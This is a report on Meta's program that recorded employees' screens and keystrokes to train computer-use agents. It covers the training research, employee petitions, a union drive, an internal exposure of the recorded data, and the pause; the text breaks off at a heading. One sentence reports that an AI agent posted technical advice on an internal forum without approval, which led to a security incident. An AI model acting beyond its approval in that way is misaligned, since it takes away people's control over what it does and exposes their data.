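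The tool captured far more than the occasional snapshots Meta announced. It recorded video of the screen, logged mouse and keyboard signals, and saved a structured description of the buttons and fields in each window. One task could produce thousands of events, so the researchers merged them into meaningful actions. For example, they turned a string of key presses into a line of typed text and reduced a long pointer movement to its start and end points.

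The AgentNet researchers used the video to match each click to the right image. An image taken at the moment of the click shows the pointer already on the button, which reveals where to click, so they used the last distinct image from before the pointer began to move. Unless MCI took far more snapshots than Meta's April description suggests, its data was considerably worse than AgentNet's for matching clicks to images.

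Plain behavior cloning did badly. After training directly on about 27,000 recordings, the researchers' model completed only 4.4% of the OSWorld tasks.

The researchers then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a commentary for every step, describing the screen, what the previous action had achieved and what to do next and why. One part of the system compared the screens before and after each action and marked steps that were wrong or unnecessary. Training skipped those steps, but the commentary on later ones could still mention the mistake and how to correct it. With commentary, a similar number of recordings produced a score of 18.5%, about four times as high. Much of the improvement came from the explanations Claude added to people's recorded actions.

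Larger models did better still. The biggest, OpenCUA-72B, scored 45.0%, up from 5.0% for the general-purpose model it started from. Recordings of people account for only part of that gain, because the researchers also trained it on 8,000 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks, among other material. But a smaller version trained without the AI-made recordings improved from 3.9% to 34.8%, which is good evidence that human recordings, suitably processed, can teach a model to use a computer.

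Average performance across three tests also improved with more recordings, by 72% when the researchers went from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu recordings and by 125% when they went from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and macOS recordings. Training on Windows and macOS recordings raised scores on Ubuntu too, though models did best on the kind of system they had trained on. These results support Meta's plan because they suggest that recordings of engineers using one set of programs could help an agent use others, and that a company with tens of thousands of employees would benefit from its size.

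Another result fits less well with the April memo. One general-purpose model was slightly better than one of the smaller OpenCUA models at locating a named item on the screen (46.5% to 45.7%), but it completed about 4% of full tasks, compared with 23% for the OpenCUA model. Finding items such as menus was evidently not the main difficulty even in 2025, and Wang and colleagues concluded that planning and reflection mattered more.

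### Whether smarter people make better recordings

A direct test of Zuckerberg's claim about ability would be easy to design. Researchers would record two groups, such as experienced engineers and ordinary contractors, performing the same tasks. They would then train identical models on equal numbers of recordings from each group and compare how the models perform on new tasks.

The OpenCUA results don't provide that comparison. Reviewers sorted the recordings into "rejected", "ok", "good" and "excellent" by how clear, varied and complex the task was, not by the ability of the person performing it. Someone of ordinary ability who chose an interesting task might have produced an "excellent" recording.

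Without Meta's engineers, but with paid annotators and much AI-written commentary, an openly available model scored slightly higher than Claude 4 Sonnet, a leading commercial model released in 2025. The researchers deliberately stopped requiring perfect recordings, because errors are useful once they have been identified. A very able person who makes no mistakes would supply fewer examples of how to recover from them.

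Zuckerberg's argument also has some indirect support. Wang and colleagues noticed that their agent, when asked to reopen a closed browser tab, sometimes used a keyboard shortcut and sometimes went through the history menu, which takes many steps, and that it could fail when it chose the menu. People who know their software well tend to take the short way, so a model that copied them would have fewer chances to go wrong. But this depends on familiarity more than intelligence, so an accountant who files expenses every week may well demonstrate the task better than a brilliant engineer who does it twice a year.

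Ability probably matters more in programming, Zuckerberg's example, than in choosing from menus. Two people can choose "Taxi" from a menu equally well, but a strong programmer and a weak one will write very different code, and a model that copies the weak one will learn to write worse code. His claim is plausible for programming and much less so for the clicks and menus that Meta gave as the reason for MCI, though the experiments here don't settle it for either.

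### Ordinary work or set tasks

A Meta spokesman told Platformer that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Wang and colleagues also wanted realism, so they recorded people on their own machines and put few constraints on how they worked. But their annotators still performed tasks for the recording, an approach that had several advantages over MCI.

The instruction matters most. Training an agent by behavior cloning requires a record of what the person was trying to do, which AgentNet's annotators wrote down. An employee claiming a taxi fare might start the claim, answer a message, look something up for a meeting and come back, without stating what she is doing. Somebody would have to work out afterwards where the task began and ended and what its goal was. An AI model could infer this fairly well, and OpenCUA used one to sharpen vague descriptions, but a wrong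 inference would teach the agent to do the wrong thing.

Ordinary work is also repetitive. The researchers gave annotators a list of about 200 programs and websites, asked for complicated tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. Meta would get an enormous number of recordings of routine actions, such as opening a calendar, and could discard most of them only after collecting them.

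Annotators could also review and edit each recording before submitting it, so they could remove a private message that had appeared on the screen. Employees under MCI had no comparable step.

The strongest argument for recording ordinary work is that its tasks can be long. AgentNet's tasks average 19 steps, while OSWorld 2.0's require hundreds, and the agents' remaining failures come mostly from losing track of things. A recording of an engineer who spends an afternoon gathering figures from six places, gets interrupted twice and notices an error at the end might contain what these agents lack. Contractors could also perform long tasks, but they would cost more and the interruptions would be artificial.

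There is a reasonable case for recording some ordinary work, but the experiments described here don't test it directly, because none compared a model trained on everyday work with one trained on set tasks. The case also supports making complete recordings of selected long jobs rather than taking occasional snapshots of everyone.

### Contractors, volunteers and practice

Contractors are the obvious alternative to employees, and AgentNet shows that contractors who agree to be recorded can produce useful data. A company has to pay them and think of the tasks in advance, but their recordings contain little private material.

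At a town hall on 2 July, Bosworth told employees that MCI would be opt-in if it returned, Paul and Rozen reported for Reuters. People who were comfortable with it could then contribute to what he called a "great human survey". Using volunteers would still address Zuckerberg's complaint that contractors are less able, since the volunteers would be Meta's own engineers.

Scale alone was a weak reason to make the program compulsory, because a fairly small group of volunteers could match the scale of the public research. If 100 volunteers each recorded 20 tasks a day of the kind in AgentNet, they would produce as many as the whole dataset in under 12 working days. A leading AI company would no doubt want much more than that, and volunteers might avoid recording some kinds of work.

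Meta also charges developers much less for its coding product if they let the company use their work to improve it. Alexandr Wang said this "contributor tier" had been popular, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). The tier gives Meta real work from capable programmers who chose to share it, although their employers and clients may have had no say.

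Developers can also let agents practice through reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times, a program checks the result, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. The agent can find methods that no person demonstrated, and it can practice without real people's messages on the screen. But somebody has to build the practice computers and write tasks whose results a program can check. Checking is easy for a task like "change the browser's home page" and difficult for one like "write a tactful reply to this customer".

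The supply of such tasks has grown. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 existing tests with inexpensive copies of the OSWorld desktop to provide more than 30,000 checkable tasks. In its experiments, both reinforcement learning and training on stored examples improved open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Practice and demonstrations work well together. A model that never succeeds gets no signal from reinforcement learning, but recordings can teach it enough to succeed sometimes. The OpenCUA models were at about that stage. The largest solved 45.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 53.2% within three. A smaller one went from 18.4% with one attempt to 39.2% with 16. These models could do many tasks only some of the time, and rewarding the successful attempts is a direct way to work on their reliability.

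Human recordings are therefore a useful source of training data, but not the only one. There is good evidence for Meta's claim that recordings can teach computer skills, but very little for its implied claim that it needed them from all its US employees.

### Slower agents, according to Zuckerberg in July

At the town hall on 2 July, ten days after the pause, Zuckerberg told employees that progress on agents had not sped up as Meta had expected since at least early March. Paul and Rozen based their report on a recording that Reuters heard. He said Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". When executives planned the reorganization in January and February, their best people had worried that the company would adapt too slowly, and they had been very optimistic about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Zuckerberg now expected larger benefits within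 three to six months.

The remark is weak evidence for or against MCI. Zuckerberg was explaining why a reorganization had not yet produced the expected benefits, and agents can progress quickly but still more slowly than an optimistic executive hoped. MCI had also run for only about two months, which left little time to process the recordings, train a model and see a result.

Meta's models improved soon afterwards. On 9 July the company released Muse Spark 1.1, and *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) announced "major gains in tool and computer use". Muse Spark 1.3 followed in early September. On OSWorld 2.0, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.3% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.9%, though the settings may have differed.

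Bosworth had told employees at the town hall that, according to Meta's review, no employee data had gone into training. If that is right, Meta made the July gains without MCI, since it must have done nearly all of the training for Muse Spark 1.1 before he spoke. It is less clear whether Meta also trained the September model without MCI, because it could have returned to the stored recordings over the summer. Employees may still have helped with both models through the draftees' work in Applied AI, which was much closer to the example Zuckerberg gave in April than screen recording was.

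## What employees objected to, in petitions and internal posts

Employees who opposed MCI objected to how Meta was getting the recordings and what it might do with them. They mostly did not discuss whether the recordings could improve Meta's models. Their reasons are unusually well documented for an internal company dispute, because the organizers of the main petition put it online and employees showed internal posts to reporters.

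### The first questions, in April

Employees began objecting on Meta's internal message boards in the days after the announcement. An engineering manager asked how to opt out, and Bosworth replied that nobody could opt out on a company laptop. Another employee told him, "Your callousness to the concerns of your own employees is concerning," according to Common Dreams, which took the exchange from The New York Times. Screenshots obtained by Platformer show Bosworth giving the same answer in slightly different words.

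Employees worried that the software would capture passwords, details of unreleased products and personal information, according to CNBC reporting summarized in HRD's *Meta back-pedal's on mouse and keystroke tracking plan*. Business Standard adds credit card details and immigration documents. Bosworth's advice about Gmail, to keep personal email off the work computer, is reasonable for credit card details but much less helpful for immigration documents. An employer that sponsors a foreign engineer usually handles part of the visa paperwork, so the engineer may have to deal with it at work.

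### What the petition demands

The *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative*, a letter to Zuckerberg and Meta's leadership, began to circulate around 7 May, a little over two weeks after the announcement. It demands that the company not collect employees' "computer-use" data, including keystrokes, mouse movements, screen content and "behavioral patterns", to train AI models. The demand covers contingent workers and interns as well as full-time staff.

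The employees' main objection is the lack of consent. They write that no company should be free to exploit its employees by "nonconsensually extracting their data" for AI training. MCI did show employees a consent request, but they had to accept it, so their acceptance wasn't consent in any useful sense.

The demand goes further than this argument. Taken literally, it would stop Meta from recording even employees who volunteered, while the argument is only against recording people without their consent. The difference didn't matter much in May, when Meta offered employees no choice, but it would matter if the company proposed a voluntary version.

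On privacy, the signers call it "inevitable" that Meta would collect and store Social Security numbers, health information and other confidential material. Software that records keystrokes and screens on thousands of laptops will sooner or later capture somebody filling in a medical form.

They also complain that employees asked which privacy reviews Meta had carried out but did not receive a completed one. The request included the "people data reviews" that, according to the letter, Meta requires before anyone processes employee data. But Bosworth had written that the project "completed a privacy review", according to Platformer. Both statements can be true, since Meta could have finished a review without showing it to anyone who asked. Meta could have settled the matter by sharing the review with its staff, even in redacted form.

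The signers took the "selective opt-out afforded to executives" as a sign that Meta's leaders had limited confidence in their own safeguards. That executives had an opt-out is the least well supported claim in the letter, which gives no evidence for it, and Bosworth mentioned no such exemption in his published replies. The claim is plausible because heise online reported that Meta expanded existing exceptions in June. Meta might also have had a good reason for an exemption, since executives read merger plans and unannounced financial results, which a company would want to keep out of a training dataset however good its safeguards were. But people in payroll and human resources also handle confidential material, so an exemption for executives alone would be hard to defend.

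### The warning about breaches

The letter warns that the program could lead to breaches and unauthorized disclosure, and cites two precedents. In 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million for storing users' passwords in plain text. In March 2026 a Meta employee followed mistaken instructions from an AI agent and exposed sensitive user data to other employees.

These precedents also give some reason to doubt the assurance in Meta's June memo, which heise online reported, that strict controls limited access to the raw data to a few engineers. Meta had failed to protect users' passwords, which are among the most sensitive kinds of data. An employee who remembered the fine could still worry, even if they believed the company was sincere.

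The assurance also addressed only who could see the data. Many of the objections were to collecting it at all, and tight access controls don't resolve that objection for someone who never agreed to be recorded.

A copy of the letter from 21 May already contains the warning, four weeks before Meta discovered that MCI data was open to its staff, so the organizers didn't add it afterward. WIRED reported that employees quickly wrote on internal forums that the exposure proved them right. They had a point, although the warning was general and did not identify the fault Meta later found.

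### A widely read post, and flyers in the bathrooms

In the week of 11 May, an engineer posted on an internal forum for programmers, urging colleagues to sign the petition. Nearly 20,000 people saw the post. The engineer called the recording "an invasion of my privacy" but described this as the selfish reason for objecting, according to WIRED's *An Engineer’s Post Protesting Laptop Surveillance Is Going Viral Inside Meta* (2026). The other reason was not wanting to live in a world that exploits people, "employees or otherwise", for their training data. The engineer considered MCI only "a small turn of the temperature knob", but typical of the systems that people would have to build in future.

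The engineer also enjoyed using AI to write software, but was nervous about its effect on the world. Not everyone who opposed MCI, then, was against AI. The post also described a decline in Meta's culture over 11 years of layoffs, budget cuts and growing pressure. The engineer had become apathetic about work, but the tracking software came as a shock.

The flyers appeared in at least five US offices on 12 May (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, Tech Policy Press). Employees left them in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers. The flyers read, "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?", according to photos Paul described for Reuters. Both the flyers and the petition cited the federal law that protects workers who organize for better conditions.

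Two employees told WIRED that the company had removed some of the posters, and that those in the bathrooms seemed to last longer. Meta declined to comment. The two anonymous accounts make it likely that posters disappeared, but they are weaker evidence that anyone ordered their removal, since office cleaners routinely take down loose paper.

WIRED had also spoken to 16 current and former employees who described morale as the lowest on record, with MCI among the main causes. Interviews like these help explain why employees are unhappy, but they are a poor guide to how many are, because contented employees rarely contact reporters.

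### The fear of training a replacement

Many employees saw the software as a way of making them help design the bots that would replace them, Paul reported. The petition's letter doesn't mention this fear, though it was one of the main objections. It also doesn't mention the layoffs, which began less than two weeks after the organizers launched the petition. The organizers may have thought privacy and consent were safer objections to raise, since they could quote Meta's own code of conduct on both.

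Bosworth's April memo about agents doing most of the work gave some basis to employees' fear of being replaced. MCI had been running for only about a month when people lost their jobs in May, so it can't have supplied their replacements, but employees had more reason to worry about later cuts.

Platformer compared the program to Taylorism, the practice a century ago of timing factory workers with stopwatches and breaking skilled labor into simple motions that managers could standardize and give to lower-paid workers. The comparison partly fits, because training an agent on recordings also means dividing a job into small steps. But Taylor's managers used their measurements to make the same workers go faster, while Meta promised not to use MCI to judge anyone's performance. Platformer expected most employees to feel no effect at first.

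In a question-and-answer session in mid-May, Bosworth acknowledged that "a tremendous number" of employees were anxious about their futures. "It's all bad," he said, according to a recording that The New York Times reviewed for the story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He was franker than most executives, but this did not resolve the objection. Better privacy protection could not have resolved it either, because a model can learn to do someone's job from recordings that contain no private information.

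### The union drive in Britain

Meta did not install the software on computers in the UK, but the program became the main reason for a union drive there. Employees were organizing with United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union, and recruited members through a website called Leanin.uk, named after *Lean In*, the book by Meta's former chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. Eleanor Payne, who represents the union, told WIRED that surveillance and the training of AI models were "the number one thing" behind the campaign. British staff worried about their American colleagues and feared that Meta would extend the program to the UK. The software could also capture messages they sent to colleagues in the US, though they may not have realized this in mid-May.

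One of the organizers, a Meta employee in London, changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began asking colleagues what they could do. The employee told Bansal that until recently most colleagues had seen high pay as a fair exchange for the risk of being laid off, but that invasive monitoring and the work of training "questionable" models had changed their minds.

The size of the campaign is unclear. Payne called the number of employees involved "significant" and unprecedented but would not disclose it. By mid-June the London organizer spoke of a good number of sign-ups and wanted to go "from hundreds to thousands". The organizer believed 500 members would be enough to win recognition. Both had an interest in making the campaign sound strong, but neither claimed to have reached 500 members.

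### How many people signed

The petition's organizers would not give WIRED a signature count in mid-May, but later reports included counts. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026), a Quartz article, cites BBC figures showing more than 1,500 signatures by early June. The table shows each count as a share of the 78,000 people Meta employed before the May layoffs.

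| Date of report | Signatures | Source | Share of 78,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | More than 1,000 | The Philadelphia Inquirer | 1.3% |
| Early June | More than 1,500 | Tolomia | 1.9% |
| 17 June | More than 1,600 | Bansal | 2.1% |
| 15 September | More than 1,800 | Business Standard | 2.3% |

The right denominator is debatable, but the alternatives all give a small share. About 70,000 people remained after the layoffs, which would raise the last figure to 2.6%. Meta recorded only its US employees, and if two thirds of the 78,000 worked there, 1,800 signatures would be about 3.5% of them. The share could also be lower, because some signers may have been contingent workers, whom the headcount might not include, and others have probably left the company since they signed.

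The number of signatures doesn't show whether most employees opposed MCI or only a small, determined minority did. If 60% of the 78,000 employees opposed it and one opponent in 26 signed, the petition would have 1,800 signatures. It would have the same number if only 5% opposed the program and nearly half of them signed.

Employees had good reasons not to sign the petition. The signatures are public, most with a full name and job title, and the petition appeared while employees were waiting to learn who would lose their jobs. Eight employees described the flyers to The New York Times on condition of anonymity because they feared retaliation. According to WIRED, some who were reluctant to sign protested quietly by delaying installing the software and putting up with a persistent notification.

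The Times also reported that more than 2,000 people had liked a post by Mack Ward, a software engineer, encouraging colleagues to sign the petition. It had just over 1,000 signatures at the time, so many who liked the post had probably not signed, perhaps because signing on a public website takes more courage than liking a post.

But employees who didn't sign the petition didn't necessarily oppose MCI either. Some will have approved of it, and others won't have cared or won't have heard of the petition. The engineer's post had nearly 20,000 views, so about a quarter of the workforce may have seen it, but the view count doesn't measure what they thought of it. An anonymous survey of a random sample of employees would measure opinion much better.

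Software engineers are the largest group among the signers at the top of two copies of the petition, but product designers, research scientists, a marketing manager and an associate general counsel (one of Meta's lawyers) also signed. Some signers gave only a first name, and it is unclear whether the organizers checked that everyone worked at Meta.

Signatures rose by about half in the two weeks after the layoffs began. Employees who had kept their jobs may have felt safer signing. Reuters also published an employee's analysis of the software's log files during those weeks, which gave them new reasons to sign.

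### The concessions of 2 June

In a memo to staff on 2 June, Kasriel wrote that Meta had heard their concerns about personal data, battery life and "wanting more control over when capturing happens". Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes to "catch up on something personal", as heise online quoted the memo. It would then restart automatically.

They could also ask for a full exemption if they were short of bandwidth or power or regularly handled sensitive information, according to Tolomia, who cites Engadget. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that the memo did not explain how Meta would decide on these requests.

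The exemption is the only specific remedy in the published accounts for people whose home internet use had jumped, though Kasriel's changes to save battery power may also have reduced the amount of data the software sent.

Six weeks earlier Bosworth had ruled out any opt-out, but employees could now enter their bank details or read a doctor's letter without Meta recording it. The exemption for people who handle sensitive information probably mattered more than the pause, because it could keep whole categories of confidential work out of the data. The Next Web concluded that Meta saw the protest as a communication problem, which seems a little unfair given that exemption.

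The pause button was nonetheless a weak protection, because employees often couldn't know in advance that something private was about to appear. In the earlier example of the taxi claim, a colleague mentions his cancer diagnosis in the chat window while the employee is filling in the form. The software may take its snapshot before she can pause it, and the colleague, who is in Dublin, can't pause it himself.

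Recording also remained the default. To avoid it for an eight-hour day, an employee would have to press pause 16 times, if Meta allowed that, and would be recorded again whenever they forgot. The published accounts of the memo did not mention deleting data that Meta had already collected.

The memo barely addressed the objections about consent and replacement. Most employees still could not refuse, and Meta was still collecting the data to build agents that could do their work. The program's opponents replied that they would keep demanding that Zuckerberg and his team "scrap MCI entirely, immediately, forever", according to Business Standard. A purely voluntary program would not meet that demand, though it would resolve most of the petition's objections about consent.

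## The internal leak, according to incident reports

Sixteen days after offering employees a pause button, Meta discovered that data it had collected from them was accessible to much of the company. Business Insider, WIRED and Reuters each saw internal documents about the incident, and two Meta executives, Kasriel and Bosworth, later explained parts of it. Meta has not published a technical account of what went wrong.

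### From Thursday to Monday

Meta discovered the exposure on Thursday, 18 June, and dealt with it within four hours, according to Kasriel. The fix later failed, but when and why are not publicly known. Particle.news' *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking AI Program After Internal Data Exposure*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, calls the problem a vulnerability and the fix a patch, which suggests a software flaw. Meta's executives instead described misplaced data and wrongly set permissions.

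An employee also filed a SEV, Meta's label for a reported internal incident, according to a Reuters story that Allwork.Space ran as *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026). The security notice WIRED saw went out on Monday, 22 June, and referred to 45,000 Hive tables, which are tables in a large data store that authorized staff can query. The SEV and the notice may be the same document, since the outlets describe their contents in nearly the same words.

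Meta then locked the data down further and marked the incident closed. Engineers commonly close an incident once they have stopped the immediate problem, sometimes long before anyone knows how it happened. Meta was still investigating in July, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*.

Tom's Hardware reported that Meta graded the incident SEV 2, the third most severe of six grades. Meta's criteria for the grade are not public.

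The leak was one of several incidents at Meta in 2026. The March incident, which the petition cited, began when an AI agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without approval, according to The Information. It received the higher grade of Sev 1, according to *AI Agent Errors Trigger Sev-1 Security Incident at Meta*, a blog post by the security vendor Kiteworks. In October, researchers found thousands of shared chats from Meta's Muse AI in public internet records, including data on employee absences, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026).

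### What the exposed data contained

The internal documentation listed "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people & performance data", according to the Reuters story. Futurism interprets the prompts as those employees gave to AI tools. Such prompts can be as revealing as messages to a colleague. An employee might paste in an unreleased product plan, for example, or ask for help wording a complaint about her manager.

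The other categories are vaguer. "Transcriptions" could mean written records of meetings or text that software extracted from something else. "Performance data" could describe how well a computer program ran, but next to the word "people" it more likely refers to employees' appraisals. If a manager wrote an appraisal in an approved program, the tracking software would have recorded it like any other work.

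The list also included "DSS sensitivity ratings (1-4)", which Reuters did not explain. These are presumably labels for how sensitive a piece of data is. The entry could mean only that the labels were visible, which would matter little, or that the exposed data came from all four levels, including the most sensitive, which would be considerably worse.

The figure of 45,000 tables doesn't show how many people were affected, because one table can hold a single line or the messages of every recorded employee. If Meta had made a separate table for each of 200 approved apps and sites, each of the four announced types of input, and each of the 58 days between the announcement and the discovery, it would have had 46,400 tables, even if it had recorded only a few hundred people. Engineers usually put successive days in the same table, so Meta probably didn't divide the data this way. But the number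 of tables may still depend more on how Meta divided the data than on the amount of private material.

The count of 45,000 tables suggests that the exposure involved more than a single file saved in the wrong folder. A program probably generated most of the tables, since nobody creates that many by hand.

### Hive tables and access control lists

Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, originally developed Hive, which is software for querying very large collections of data. The data is stored in ordinary files, and a separate catalog, the metastore, records which files belong to which table and what each column contains. This lets an analyst request, for example, every chat message from a certain week without knowing where the files are.

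An access control list names the people, groups and programs allowed to read or change a set of data. Before running a query, the system checks whether the person asking is on the list, by name or as a member of a group. If a table's list has five names on it and somebody adds a group that includes all employees, every employee gets access to the table.

The outcome also depends on what happens when nobody sets a list. *Hive metastore table access control (legacy)*, from the data software company Databricks, describes one possible arrangement, in which all users of a computing cluster can read everything in the built-in Hive metastore unless an administrator turns on table access control. Owners can then grant, deny or revoke permission for particular tables, as Databricks' *Hive metastore privileges and securable objects (legacy)* explains. The company now recommends a newer system that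 lets customers manage and audit access in one place.

Meta runs its own systems, and their default settings are not public. The Databricks documents show only that a Hive table can be open to everyone without anyone choosing to open it.

### Bosworth's explanation

Bosworth gave Meta's fullest explanation in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, filmed in late June and released in July. He called the data "quite secure" and said only a handful of people could access it. But a researcher "working downstream with that data" had put it in the wrong place, according to The Next Web. The data had been transformed by then. Bosworth said there had been no breach and Meta did not suspect foul play.

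"Downstream" means the researcher worked with data that had been through earlier stages of processing. Meta would have had to process the recordings before training a model on them, as OpenCUA did with its own. Each stage can produce new tables, and each table needs its own protection.

If Bosworth and the security notice were describing the same data, the transformation evidently left full prompts and private conversations in it.

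Bosworth had also attributed the incident to wrongly set access permissions. The two explanations can both be true, since the researcher may have saved the data in a place where the permissions were too broad. But they assign responsibility differently. Attributing the incident to one researcher's mistake makes it sound like bad luck. People who handle data all day will sometimes save it in the wrong place, so a system that lets one such mistake expose colleagues' conversations to the whole company has a design problem.

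### An invented example of an open copy

This example shows how data can pass from a well-guarded table to an unguarded one. The table names, people and order of events are invented.

Meta stores the recording of the taxi claim, including the image in which a colleague mentions his cancer diagnosis, in a table called raw_recordings. Five engineers can read it. One of them, a researcher, wants to know whether a model can fill in a form while following a conversation. She runs a query that extracts the text from the images and saves it in a new table, screen_text, in a shared workspace where all employees can read new tables by default. Every night, a program turns that text into a third table, training_examples, in the same workspace.

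| Event | Who can read raw_recordings | Who can read screen_text | Who can read training_examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta stores the recording | Five engineers | Does not exist yet | Does not exist yet |
| The researcher saves the text | Five engineers | All employees | Does not exist yet |
| The nightly program runs | Five engineers | All employees | All employees |
| An engineer discovers screen_text and restricts it | Five engineers | Five engineers | All employees |
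| A colleague discovers training_examples and restricts it | Five engineers | Five engineers | Five engineers |
| The nightly program deletes and rebuilds training_examples | Five engineers | Five engineers | All employees |

The researcher needs permission to read the first table and to create a new one, and she has both. The original table's access control list doesn't apply to text copied into the new table unless somebody has designed the system to carry it over.

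The engineer who restricts screen_text could honestly report that the problem is fixed, because he doesn't know about the other copy. His colleague then restricts that copy too, but the nightly program replaces the table and gives the new one the default permissions. The diagnosis is readable again the next morning, although nobody has changed a setting.

An auditor who looked only at raw_recordings would never have found anything wrong. Meta could therefore have been right that only a few engineers had access to the raw data, even while thousands of people could read the conversations it contained.

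This fits what is known about the incident fairly well, since it would explain the transformed data, the large number of tables and a fix that failed after appearing to work. But other explanations fit too. Somebody at Meta could have removed one large group from an access control list and missed another, or overlooked some of the tables on Thursday.

Companies can prevent open copies by making new tables private by default, or by having every copy inherit the restrictions of its source. Both methods slow researchers down because they have to request access more often, but that seems reasonable for recordings of colleagues' private messages.

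### Who could read the data, and who did

Far more employees could have read the data than Meta intended. Meta confirmed the incident, and Reuters reported from internal documents that all staff had access. Reading a Hive table usually takes some technical skill, so many employees in sales or recruiting might not have known how to open one, even with permission.

It isn't known whether any employees opened their colleagues' recordings, and no published report identifies one who did. Meta has a vast number of tables, and most employees would have had no reason to come across these. But MCI was one of the most resented projects in the company, and some engineers had already gone through the log files on their own laptops. If the security notice went out before Meta had finished locking the tables, curious colleagues would also have learned from it what to search for.

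Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said on 22 June that the company had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed by Meta employees." This does not rule out that employees opened the data. The investigation was still under way, and "improperly" could exclude employees who opened a table as part of their ordinary work. Large data stores normally log queries, so Meta could probably find out how many people had read the affected tables, but it has not published a number.

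Nor has Meta disclosed whose conversations were in the tables, which could include those of employees abroad who never had the software.

The length of the exposure is just as unclear. Kasriel's four hours are the time Meta took to respond after discovering the problem, not the time the data was open. The data could have been open for weeks before 18 June, though no longer than the program had been running, which was about two months. After the fix failed, some of it was open again, or still open, for up to four more days.

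### The comment about tax and medical records

Employees reacted angrily to the news. One called in the SEV discussion for a deeper investigation. That employee's comment became the most widely quoted reaction:

"I have accessed both personal tax and medical information through my work computer," the employee wrote, adding that "many thousands" of others had done the same. In the same comment, the employee recalled the promise of "aggressive filtering".

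The employee was describing what people had looked at on computers that MCI could record. The employee didn't claim that anybody had found tax or medical records in the exposed tables, or even that MCI had captured them. The "many thousands" must be an estimate, but it is plausible because plenty of people open letters from doctors or accountants at work.

Some later accounts turned the comment into a stronger claim. HR Brew, citing Quartz, listed one employee's personal tax and medical records among the data left accessible. Allwork.Space's subheading for the Reuters story also describes such information as reportedly accessible across the company. The story itself quotes the comment without making that claim.

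The tables may well have contained tax or medical records, since the software had probably captured some in two months of recording. But no published evidence shows that any such records got past any filtering and ended up in one of the exposed copies.

The quoted comments are also a poor measure of employee opinion. Even how many people made them is uncertain, because Quartz (2026) attributes two angry remarks to one employee and Futurism attributes them to two.

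### What became of the earlier promises

Meta had made several promises about the data between April and early June. The exposure broke some of them more clearly than others.

| Promise | What the incident shows |
|---|---|
| Only a few engineers can reach the raw data | Many more people could reach data derived from it; the raw data may have stayed restricted |
| The same protection as Meta's other sensitive datasets | Either this data did not get that protection, or the protection allows open copies |
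| Safeguards for "sensitive content" | The exposed data included private conversations |
| Summaries instead of the exact words typed | The exposed data included "full prompts", possibly recorded before this change |
| Data "dissociated" from employees' identities | Unknown, although conversations and appraisals often contain names |
| No use of the data to assess performance | No evidence that Meta broke this promise |

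Meta could argue that it kept its promise about engineers, because the promise referred to "raw" data and Bosworth described the misplaced data as transformed. But employees who read the June memo wanted to know who could see their messages, and few would have guessed that processing the messages might change that. If Meta meant to protect only the original copy, the promise gave employees very little protection.

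Bosworth compared the MCI data with other sensitive datasets to reassure employees. But if the MCI data did receive the usual protection, a researcher could presumably expose other sensitive data, including users' data, in the same way.

NDTV also contrasted the leak with Meta's statement at launch that it would not use the data for any other purpose. The exposure was a security failure, but it doesn't show that Meta used the data for another purpose. That would have required somebody to open the data and act on it. Nothing suggests that any manager searched the tables for a member of their team, but the ability to do so would have made the promise about appraisals hard to enforce.

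The same goes for Zuckerberg's assurance that no human was watching. The exposure meant that people could read the recordings, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

### The privacy review

Bosworth acknowledged that Meta's implementation of the program had fallen short of its privacy review, according to Futurism. His admission is among the strongest evidence in the affair because he had defended the program since April and had little to gain by conceding the failure.

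It also changes how much weight the executives' earlier references to reviews deserve. Those reviews may have been good, but a privacy review of this kind examines how a team intends to collect, store and protect data, and employees needed to know whether the team had followed its plans. With a copy of the completed review, the petition's organizers could at least have compared the required protections with what Meta disclosed in June.

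WIRED pointed out that AI has taken over some of Meta's reviews. This is a fair concern, because an AI model might approve a plan that an experienced person would have questioned. But there is no public evidence that AI reviewed MCI. If Bosworth is right, what Meta built also didn't meet the reviewers' requirements, so using a human reviewer instead of an AI would not have solved the problem by itself.

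Somebody also needed to test the finished system. An engineer outside the project could have logged in with an ordinary employee's permissions, searched for tables containing MCI data and tried to open them. That test would have taken little time, and Meta could have repeated it every day, including on the Friday after the first fix.

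## The pause, according to Meta's statements and later reporting

Meta announced the pause to reporters on 22 June in a one-sentence statement from a spokesperson, Tracy Clayton. *Meta Stops Employee Tracking Program Over Security Concerns* (Ramirez, 2026) quotes the statement in full. Clayton said that Meta had "carefully designed this program with privacy safeguards", had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data, and was "pausing it while we investigate". A spokesman also told the BBC that the program was "on pause for now".

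Bosworth admitted to employees that what Meta had built fell short of its own privacy review. This is compatible with the public statement, which mentioned only the design, since engineers can implement a careful design badly.

WIRED learned of the pause several hours before Meta told its employees, and the software was still running on some laptops that afternoon. One fairly innocent explanation is that WIRED and Business Insider already had internal documents and were asking for comment, so a spokesperson had to answer them that day. But employees had complained since April about how little Meta told them, and the late notice probably added to their frustration.

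The delay in switching off the software is also unsurprising, because each laptop has to receive the new setting, and one that is asleep or offline receives it late. Meta could have set its servers to reject new recordings immediately, even while the software kept running. It is unclear whether Meta did this, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept that afternoon's recordings.

### Who made the decision

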